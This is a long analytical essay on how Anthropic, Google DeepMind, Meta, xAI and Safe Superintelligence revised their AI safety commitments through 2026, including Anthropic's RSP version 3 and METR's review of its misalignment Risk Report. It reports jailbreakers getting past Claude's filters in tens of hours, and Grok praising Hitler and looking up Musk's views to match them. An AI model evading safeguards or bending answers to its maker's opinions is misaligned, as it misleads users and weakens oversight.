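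Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a written rule had helped the company defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Stopping them takes more than a good classifier. Engineers have to build the classifier into every product and keep it cheap to run, somebody has to deal with customers who want an exemption, and the companies that resell Claude have to use the same filters. All these people have other priorities, but because the RSP had made the goal public, anyone who got in its way met resistance. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved the goal without something very much like the RSP, but he isn't sure it deserved so much effort.

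It is also unclear how much protection the filters provide. In the discussion under Karnofsky's essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, estimated that getting past any model's safeguards would take about ten hours of work. Another commenter pointed out that his example involved a chemical weapon, which the filters did not target at the time. A researcher whose team had got past the biological filters said this took roughly 40 person-hours and that the flaw had since been fixed. A serious terrorist group could put in that much work, but it would have to send Claude many suspicious requests, which would give Anthropic a chance to notice.

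The results for security were more mixed. Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its systems, which made it slow to copy something as large as a frontier model's weights. Karnofsky thought this was a reasonable bet, but he worried that the focus on stolen weights had drawn attention away from ordinary security work.

Anthropic also made the security standard easier to meet. About a week before releasing Opus 4, it changed the RSP so that ASL-3 no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Karnofsky wrote that protecting the weights from sophisticated insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available. He may well be right, but staff feel less pressure from a deadline if the company can relax the requirement a week beforehand. The forecast that the policy would force Anthropic to build safeguards is therefore **borne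 out** for the filters and only **partly borne out** for security.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic's plan for persuading other companies and governments depended on clear thresholds. The company would test a model, find that it had become dangerous, and show them the evidence. In practice, the tests were often inconclusive.

Biology was the main example. Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the biological tests it could run quickly, so it couldn't make a strong argument that the risk was low. But a model can answer hard questions about pathogens without being able to guide a novice through months of laboratory work, so passing these tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity". Nine months after activating ASL-3, and despite paying for a large trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

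A company can choose its own safeguards based on a suspicion, as Anthropic did in May 2025, but it needs much better evidence to persuade a competitor to adopt the same safeguards or a legislature to require them. Karnofsky admitted that he had expected models to cross a single line early enough for companies to avoid serious risk, but late enough for a warning to convince governments. He now thinks there could be a vast gap between the point where companies need to act and the point where governments would be convinced.

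Anthropic's assessment of this part of its plan soon looked too pessimistic. Two months later it announced Mythos, and the model's hacking ability alarmed Washington as no biology test had. Hacking ability is easier to demonstrate, because a model proves it by finding a serious flaw in widely used software. The RSP's thresholds had little to do with this reaction, though. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that hacking had never been a formal risk category in the policy, and that the new version had just removed the references to it. Anthropic was right in 2023 that frightening evidence could influence a government, but it had set its thresholds for a different kind of evidence.

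### What version 3 replaced

Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead". He denied that the company was making a U-turn. The table compares the old and new rules, based mainly on the analysis by Williams and Freund at GovAI, an AI governance research institute.

| Subject | Before | Version 3, February 2026 |
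|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | No commitment to pause |
| Future safeguards | Start high, and lower them if rivals do less | Start lower, and raise them if rivals do more or Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Stopping states from stealing model weights | Required for much stronger models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| First threshold for automated research | A model that could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic | A model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
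| Plans | Safeguards specified two levels ahead | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals |
| Reporting | Reports on individual models | Risk Reports every three to six months on the overall danger, including some models used only inside the company |

Version 3 turned an exception to the old pause rule into the normal case. In 2023, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, but it would have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

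Anthropic retained some commitments that don't depend on its rivals. It will maintain its ASL-3 protections, and it will try to match a competitor's better safeguards if they cost about the same. If it goes ahead with a model partly because rivals' models are just as risky, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission. Anthropic must get an independent review only if a model is extremely capable and the company has removed a significant part of the report before publishing it.

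The roadmap's goals include an automated way of attacking Anthropic's own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, and proposals for laws that grow stricter as the risk rises. Karnofsky compared this kind of goal to running a race, in which a runner who tries to beat a personal record will usually finish faster than one who tries to beat the world record. Williams and Freund liked the extra openness but pointed out that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

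### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of RSPs in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. He is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a financial interest in its success. His arguments still deserve attention, partly because they are unflattering to his employer.

Karnofsky's main objection to the old Responsible Scaling Policy was that it gave Anthropic a reason to underestimate its own models. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that models would cross the next major capability thresholds within about two years. The policy would then have required protection against state-backed hackers, which Karnofsky thought was impossible in that time without a pause that might last years. Anyone who judged that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore greatly damage the company, and in his view the public would gain little,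 because other developers would continue their work. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models fell short of the thresholds. He had felt that pressure himself, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments.

This is a real problem, but Anthropic could have addressed it by keeping the pause and letting an outside body decide when a model had crossed a threshold. That is the usual remedy when a company has a stake in the result of a test. Karnofsky would probably answer that the pause was a bad idea even when the measurement was right.

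He wrote that RSPs were meant to make companies work harder on safeguards, test practices that laws could later require, and build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. The record supports him, since METR's first article on the idea suggested an exception to pausing for a company whose rivals were rushing ahead, provided it said openly that its own work was no longer safe. In October 2023 Paul Christiano also argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary action would not be enough, and that RSPs would make effective regulation easier to introduce.

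Karnofsky also expected that if Anthropic paused alone, it would backfire, making the company look "deluded and over-alarmist" and making it easier for competitors to raise money and hire people. He did not rule out a future pause, but thought nobody could write down the right conditions in advance. He predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of this sort of policy.

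OpenAI tested that prediction within six months, when it began the first of two pauses, partly because of the "Critical" level in its own framework. Both pauses were short, so Karnofsky can still say they were not significant. But OpenAI was the company that paused, even though, unlike Anthropic, it had never made pausing the centre of its safety policy.

### "Binds them to a mast"

Habryka accepted much of Karnofsky's argument about the old policy, which he considered unworkable, but he objected to what Anthropic's staff had told people about it. In the discussion of version 3, he wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to a mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. He said they had contrasted the RSP with any vague promises about the frontier and told him to hold Anthropic to it.

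He quoted an exchange with Hubinger as an example. Someone had complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear, cited the commitment in the text and accused the critic of not having read it. In 2026 Hubinger defended this answer, saying that he had been explaining what the policy required and had never denied that Anthropic might change it. He also said he had always maintained that RSPs would work only if they led to regulation, which he now considered extremely unlikely.

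Habryka compared this to a website operator who assures a worried user that the site will never share private messages, then changes the privacy policy a week later and shares them. The assurance was accurate at the time, but the user wanted to know what would happen to the messages. The comparison is persuasive because people who asked about the RSP likewise wanted to know what Anthropic would do when it had a lot to lose by stopping.

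Other evidence supports his account of how staff presented the policy. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, had introduced it to sceptics in an essay titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. He had also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause, but a prediction market on the question had fallen to about 0% by spring 2026. Drake Thomas, another employee, acknowledged that in 2023 and 2024 many colleagues had described the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and admitted taking part in it. Karnofsky agreed that people had easily got the impression of a binding promise, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

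Some critics had predicted this. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a dialogue from late 2023, one speaker said that Anthropic's policy lacked teeth, called the undefined ASL-4 rules a big IOU, and feared that the policy would get people "off of Anthropic's back" and then come to nothing. The other speaker was moderately optimistic that Anthropic would work out ASL-4's tests and safeguards before it needed ASL-3. When ASL-3 took effect, the safeguards for ASL-4 were still largely undefined, and in 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole scheme for later models.

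One of the commenters on version 3 told Habryka, "I think your perspective on RSPs aged better than mine", and promised to explain why. The commenter was probably referring to that dialogue, and still disagreed with significant parts of Habryka's wider argument.

Habryka argued that people worried about AI should have campaigned for immediate limits in 2023, instead of putting so much talent into tests and conditional promises. Karnofsky drew the opposite lesson, because he had seen even less political support for immediate limits than for conditional ones. Even if Habryka's forecast about Anthropic was right, it doesn't settle this dispute. The bills before Congress in December 2026 show more support for limits than Karnofsky saw in February, but most of them still rely on the kind of tests that Habryka thought had received too much effort.

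### METR reads the Risk Report

Version 3 replaced Anthropic's promise to stop with a promise to tell the public how dangerous its models are. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, tests whether the public can rely on what Anthropic tells it.

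METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

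The review is good news for the new system in one way, because Anthropic let a critical outsider see more than the public could, and the outsider published an embarrassing conclusion. The policy did not yet require such a review. In its March 2023 statement, Anthropic had planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models, and to develop models above a certain capability only if they met safety standards. By late 2026 it was taking independent evaluation more seriously than before, but it was no longer firmly committed to making development depend on safety standards.

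The content of the review is more worrying, because if the models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, they will become less safe as they improve. METR had found that Anthropic was improving them about twice as fast as before, and version 3 does not oblige the company to slow down in response. Chris Painter of METR had warned TIME in February that, without clear thresholds, danger might increase gradually and never set off an alarm.

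METR's finding is also hard to reconcile with another of Anthropic's early principles. In the same 2023 statement, the company wrote that it should always act as though safety might be close to impossible, unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. METR's review suggests that Anthropic doesn't have that evidence. Version 3 may still be compatible with the principle, since Anthropic can argue that falling behind would make matters worse. But in 2023 it described halting AI progress as a possible response to such a situation, and it now has no rule that would require it to stop.

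### A thousand signatures

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit working to reduce catastrophic risks, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for limits on AI. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

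The statement is evidence of lost trust rather than of new dangers. Its signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and the second group may simply resent Anthropic's support for regulation. It also appeared three weeks after Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, when bad publicity would hurt most. "Not safe" is an absolute judgement, so it can apply even to a company that leads its industry on safety, as Anthropic did in the Future of Life Institute's July index with a C+, the best grade given.

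The charge about self-improving AI is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic doesn't deny that it uses Claude to speed up its own research. It would reply that it is better to have a careful company at the frontier than a careless one. It made the same argument in 2023, but back then it also promised to stop if it couldn't keep its models safe, whereas a sceptic now has to trust the company's judgement.

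### Learning or a broken promise?

Anthropic had two good reasons to rewrite its policy. It had spent heavily on trying to find out whether its models could help make biological weapons, but the results did not give it the clear threshold that its policy needed. It also learned that a penalty as large as a pause can distort the judgement of the people who decide whether to impose it.

Most of the other reasons were already known. METR wrote in 2023 that voluntary commitments would not be enough, and Habryka had long told Anthropic's staff that no company could protect its models from state-backed hackers as the RSP required. Karnofsky himself wrote that the lack of sufficient regulation was "not a very recent update". A company that knew it might face this choice should have said in 2023 that it would pause only if others did. It would have received less praise for that commitment, but the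 later change would have caused less anger.

Anthropic's policy had always allowed revisions, so the change did not violate its written terms. But it did break the promise that many employees had described to people deciding whether to work for the company, invest in it or oppose it. In its defence, Anthropic changed the rules openly, before it had a model that would have required it to either pause or break them. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first, but came to prefer an open change to keeping a commitment that Anthropic would not have followed.

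Anthropic can still show restraint under Version 3. Two months after adopting it, the company withheld Mythos from general sale because of the model's hacking ability, although no pause rule required this. Such decisions may somewhat reassure rivals and governments, but they can't base plans on them, because Anthropic is free to decide differently next time.

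## How did Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Safe Superintelligence change theirs?

OpenAI and Anthropic explained their changes of strategy at length. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI usually explained theirs in a few sentences or not at all, so their products are often better evidence of how their strategies changed than their statements are. Safe Superintelligence, the start-up Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, had no products by the end of 2025, but Sutskever had publicly discussed why he might abandon its original plan.

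### Google DeepMind speeds up

DeepMind began as a research lab that published much of its work and left selling products to others. Hassabis wanted it to proceed like a scientific institute and perhaps pause to study its systems once they came close to AGI. That plan depended on Google being able to wait, and after ChatGPT's release Google felt it no longer could.

On 20 April 2023, four months after Google's "code red", Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other leading AI research group. He wrote that this would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind. Hassabis took charge of the combined lab. Five months earlier, he had told TIME that he advocated against moving fast and breaking things. In a note to staff, published by Google DeepMind (2023), he now wrote that they needed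 "to work with greater speed" and make decisions more simply. He also added a vice-president of product to his leadership team.

Hassabis mentioned neither ChatGPT nor OpenAI in the note. He justified the speed by citing the good AI could do, and promised to be "bold and responsible". Given the timing, competition is a much better explanation for the speed.

The merger helped Google catch up. Gemini 3 beat its rivals in late 2025 and led OpenAI to declare its own code red, according to Fortune (2026). Google had fallen behind the leading American labs again by August 2026, but Gemini 4 put it back among the leaders that autumn.

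Google also became more secretive. Its researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI later built ChatGPT on that design, giving Google a reason to publish less. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. One researcher found it unimaginable that the company would publish the transformer research today, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

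Anthropic had also withheld research, to avoid speeding up the whole field. An embargo may slow competitors whatever its motive, but the motive affects which papers a lab holds back. A lab with a product to protect has a reason to hide flaws that a lab worried about a race would still want to publish. The Financial Times also found that DeepMind had grown more reluctant to release papers that made Gemini look worse than its rivals.

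The publication rules may have led some scientists to leave DeepMind. A quarter of the researchers and advanced engineers who left in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, according to Zeki, a firm that analyses the movement of AI talent (Fortune, 2026). Zeki suggested that the rules had weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. That is plausible, but Anthropic was growing so fast that it would probably have drawn people away anyway.

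### The weapons pledge

Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. The promise followed an outcry over Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) by the privacy group EPIC. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's leaders obtained an assurance that nobody would use their technology for military or surveillance purposes, TIME reported.

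On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the 2018 pledge, which had appeared under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue" (Love, Solon and Alba, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025). Its new principles call for "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" (The Star, *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons*, 2025). Because they describe how Google should work instead of ruling out whole types of product, as the old text did, the company could accept almost any contract and argue that it complied.

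Hassabis defended the new principles in a blog post with James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president. They cited "global competition" in an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape" (Jersey Evening Post, 2025) and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" (Fortune, 2025). That is a reason for a democracy to want military AI, but it doesn't explain why Google had thought otherwise in 2018, a year after China published its plan to lead the world in AI. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had since changed many people's minds about defence work, and perhaps the arrival of a new American president two weeks before the announcement had too.

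Hassabis has been more consistent about international coordination. In October 2023 he told the Guardian that the world should start with something like the UN's climate panel and might eventually need an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. At Davos in January 2026 he said that a slightly slower pace might be better for society but would require coordination. Racing while asking everyone to slow down together is consistent if he believes that slowing down alone achieves nothing, though this position doesn't require Google to slow down until the others agree.

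In 2022 Hassabis had suggested, with fewer conditions, that labs might pause once AI could produce original scientific theories. OpenAI's models have since done mathematics that is at least close to that, and Google has not announced a pause. His forecast that labs would become more careful as AGI approached was **not borne out** at his own lab, which released products faster and published less between 2022 and 2025.

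### Meta's bet on open weights

In his July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg also expected open models to become the industry standard, as the free operating system Linux had displaced the closed versions of Unix, and Llama models to be the most advanced in the industry from 2025. He wrote that Meta could afford to give its models away because it did not make its money by selling access to AI.

The claim about Llama was **not borne out**. Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025, and Meta postponed Behemoth, the largest version. Zuckerberg then hired a new, very expensive team and named it Meta Superintelligence Labs.

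On 30 July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg published Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short statement about giving everyone an AI that helps them pursue their own goals. He still wanted to spread the benefits as widely as possible, but he wrote that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A year earlier he had presented open release as the way to make AI safe. The shift was smaller than these two statements suggest, because he had told Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta would not release a model openly if its abilities made that irresponsible.

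What Meta did in 2026 was more complicated than either text suggests.

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark, Meta's first reasoning model | Closed |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, small enough for a laptop | Open |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder, Meta's most capable model | Closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, a version of an earlier model | Open, with limits on commercial use |

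At first, outsiders could use Muse Spark almost only through Meta's own apps. Fortune (2026) called it "even more proprietary" than the models Meta's rivals sold. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described the model as a pivot from Meta's open strategy and noted that Meta's shares rose 6%.

Money explains Meta's decision to close Muse Spark better than safety does, since the model was weaker than its competitors' best. Llama had underwhelmed Silicon Valley, and Meta began to favour models it could keep to itself and charge for, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*. That change removed the condition under which Zuckerberg had said Meta could afford to be open.

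Zuckerberg partly returned to open releases that August. In his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he called balance of power "the foundation of safety". He could not understand why people who thought AI would make most of humanity irrelevant "would rush to build that future". In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others discussed. He also promised that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each release met them.

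The essay had a commercial side. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg presented open releases as America's answer to the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot. The article also suggested that Meta wanted to regain momentum after falling short of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Meta's Muse Spark Open is a serious open model, with 816 billion parameters, or weights, and it runs on two powerful desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta gave it extra safety training because its weights are open. But three days earlier Meta had launched a better model, which is available to developers and subscribers, according to its *Muse Wonder* (2026). For its strongest models, then, Meta has replaced open weights with free or affordable access. People can use these models, but Meta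 still decides what the models will do and can switch them off. If the danger is centralisation, this access does little to reduce it, because one company keeps the best weights.

### Did DeepSeek prove Zuckerberg right?

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, concluded that open models were overtaking closed ones. DeepSeek had built on open research and software, some of it from Meta, and it published smaller versions of R1 made by further training Meta's Llama models. Zuckerberg told investors that he thought the world would settle on one open standard, that he wanted it to be American, and that the news had strengthened his conviction.

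R1 did support Zuckerberg's general argument, since it was evidence that an open model could come close to the best closed ones and that keeping American weights secret would not stop China from building good models. But he had also bet on Llama, and DeepSeek hurt that bet by giving developers a better open model. A company that gives its models away earns little from them directly, so it needs the influence that comes with setting the standard. Meta released a closed flagship within about fifteen months.

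The forecast that open models would become the standard has therefore proved **partly correct**. Open models are widely used, but the best of them are Chinese, and the most capable models overall remain closed.

The claim that wide access makes AI safer is **not yet tested**. Outside researchers have learned a great deal from open weights, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had used a Llama model to build a military chatbot, against Meta's terms. Zuckerberg could reply that keeping Llama closed would have changed little, since China has good models of its own. His more important argument is that well-resourced institutions would use open AI to hold smaller bad actors in check. That argument concerns models more dangerous than any that have been openly released so far.

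### Musk goes from a pause to xAI

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Labs and outside experts were to use the time to write common safety rules, and governments were to step in if the labs refused. The signatories, who included Musk, complained of an "out-of-control race". Musk had incorporated xAI on 9 March, according to Nevada's company records.

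Critics suspected that Musk wanted time to catch up. Strictly speaking, he did what he had asked of others, because xAI's first model, Grok-1, came out more than seven months after the letter and was weaker than GPT-4 by the company's own account. The other labs did not pause. At xAI's launch in July 2023, Musk said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. He now shared the other labs' premise that somebody would build it anyway.

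Musk bet that an AI seeking the truth would be safer than one trained to be polite. In April 2023 he called this idea "TruthGPT". By 2025 Grok was answering questions publicly on his social network, X, so anyone could see how the idea worked out.

In February users discovered an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval. On 14 May Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed another unauthorised change and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

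In June Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called the answer objectively false and said he was working on it. He also said he would use Grok to rewrite the whole body of human knowledge and remove the errors, then train it on the result.

The worst failure came on 8 July, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", days after an update that Musk had praised. In its apology, xAI blamed instructions, active for 16 hours, that told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". After xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a contested question. xAI explained that the model could identify who had made it and looked up its maker's views to match them.

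Musk's claim that a curious superintelligence would want to keep people around remains **not yet tested**. But xAI's experience counts against the idea that a company can avoid choosing an AI's values by telling it to pursue the truth. Someone still has to decide which sources the model should rely on and what to do when it gives an unwelcome answer, and at xAI that was often Musk. After the worst failures, the company rewrote the model's instructions by hand, much as a lab does when it programs morality into a model.

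xAI's strategy has otherwise changed little. It is still trying to catch up quickly, with the thinnest safety work of the five labs. It had begun as a benefit corporation but gave up that status by May 2024, as CNBC discovered more than a year later. At the launch of Grok 4, Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". In 2023 he had at least offered an account of how xAI would make the outcome better.

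### Sutskever reconsiders the straight shot

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a former colleague at OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple (Hetzner, 2024). SSI announced that it would have "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" and would sell nothing until it had built one, the opposite of iterative deployment. The founders expected that having no customers or launch dates would let them keep safety ahead of capabilities and "scale in peace".

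Market pressure affected SSI too, though less than it affected the bigger labs. Investors put $3 billion into the company, and in 2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy it. Sutskever declined, and Gross left for Meta.

On 25 November 2025 Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw merit in the plan. A company that sells products has to join what he called the rat race and make difficult trade-offs. The Decoder reported that SSI could also spend its computing power on research instead of serving customers. But he gave two reasons why it might change course. The first, a practical one, was that superintelligence might take a long time. He guessed five to twenty years.

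His second reason was that labs have to show the public what AI can do, because people can't imagine systems that don't exist yet. He thought this was true even of most people who work on AI. Reading an essay about what AI will do, he argued, affects people far less than watching an AI do it. He now attached more importance to releasing AI in steps and in advance, and expected that governments and the public would want to act once they saw how powerful it was. He said that "even in the straight shot scenario, you would still do a gradual release", in a passage that Marketing AI Institute read as hedging on the company's founding promise.

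Sutskever's opinion on this subject counts for more than OpenAI's, because OpenAI makes its money from releases, while he had raised billions of dollars on a promise not to release anything. He still has some financial interest in releases, though, because a company that may need twenty years will probably need some revenue.

Altman wanted people to meet weak systems first, whereas Sutskever wanted them to see powerful ones because he thought weak systems don't convey what is coming. Later events fit Sutskever's view better, because Washington changed course after Mythos, not after three years of chatbots. Few people could use Mythos at the time, which suggests that a lab can make its point with a demonstration. If so, Sutskever's argument is a reason for SSI to show its work to governments and outside experts, but only a weak reason to sell it.

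He also predicted that the other labs would become much more paranoid about safety once AI began to feel powerful. He said their staff did not yet find it powerful because they saw its mistakes every day. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 fit that prediction. Zuckerberg moved the other way, warning that August that delaying American releases "even by a month" could be a significant risk.

### Did the strategies converge?

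| Developer | Starting bet | Where it had moved by late 2026 | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Gradual release, with capped profits | Ordinary shares, then pauses and a call for shared limits | Competition, then hacking by its own agents |
| Anthropic | A safety lab that would pause if safeguards were late | No commitment to pause | Pausing alone would not help |
| Google DeepMind | Careful, published research | Fast products, delayed papers, no weapons pledge | Faster benefits, and rivalry between countries |
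| Meta | Open weights as the standard | Best models closed, lesser ones open | Safety, then Chinese competition |
| Safe Superintelligence | No release before superintelligence | Open to earlier release (as of November 2025) | People must see powerful AI to understand it |
| xAI | A truth-seeking competitor | Little change | None needed |
| DeepSeek | Open weights | No change | None needed |

The five big American labs have become much more alike as businesses. Each sells access to its best model and keeps the weights secret, though OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have also released the weights of smaller or older models. All five have also converged on military work. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta offered Llama to American defence agencies that November. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google,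 OpenAI and xAI.

The labs still disagree about how to respond to the danger. OpenAI wants common limits on capability, Hassabis wants international institutions, and Zuckerberg thinks the greater risk is slowing down. Sutskever predicted to Patel that as AI became more powerful, the labs would find ways to talk to each other and would agree that the first superintelligence must care about people. OpenAI's proposal for shared limits is a step toward that kind of cooperation, but so far the labs agree much more about products than about safety.

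Competition explains the labs' convergence better than shared learning does. They became alike where being different would lose them customers or contracts, and they still disagree on questions that have little effect on their business. DeepSeek and SSI held out longest, and both had other sources of money. A Chinese hedge fund paid for DeepSeek's early models, and SSI's investors had agreed to wait.
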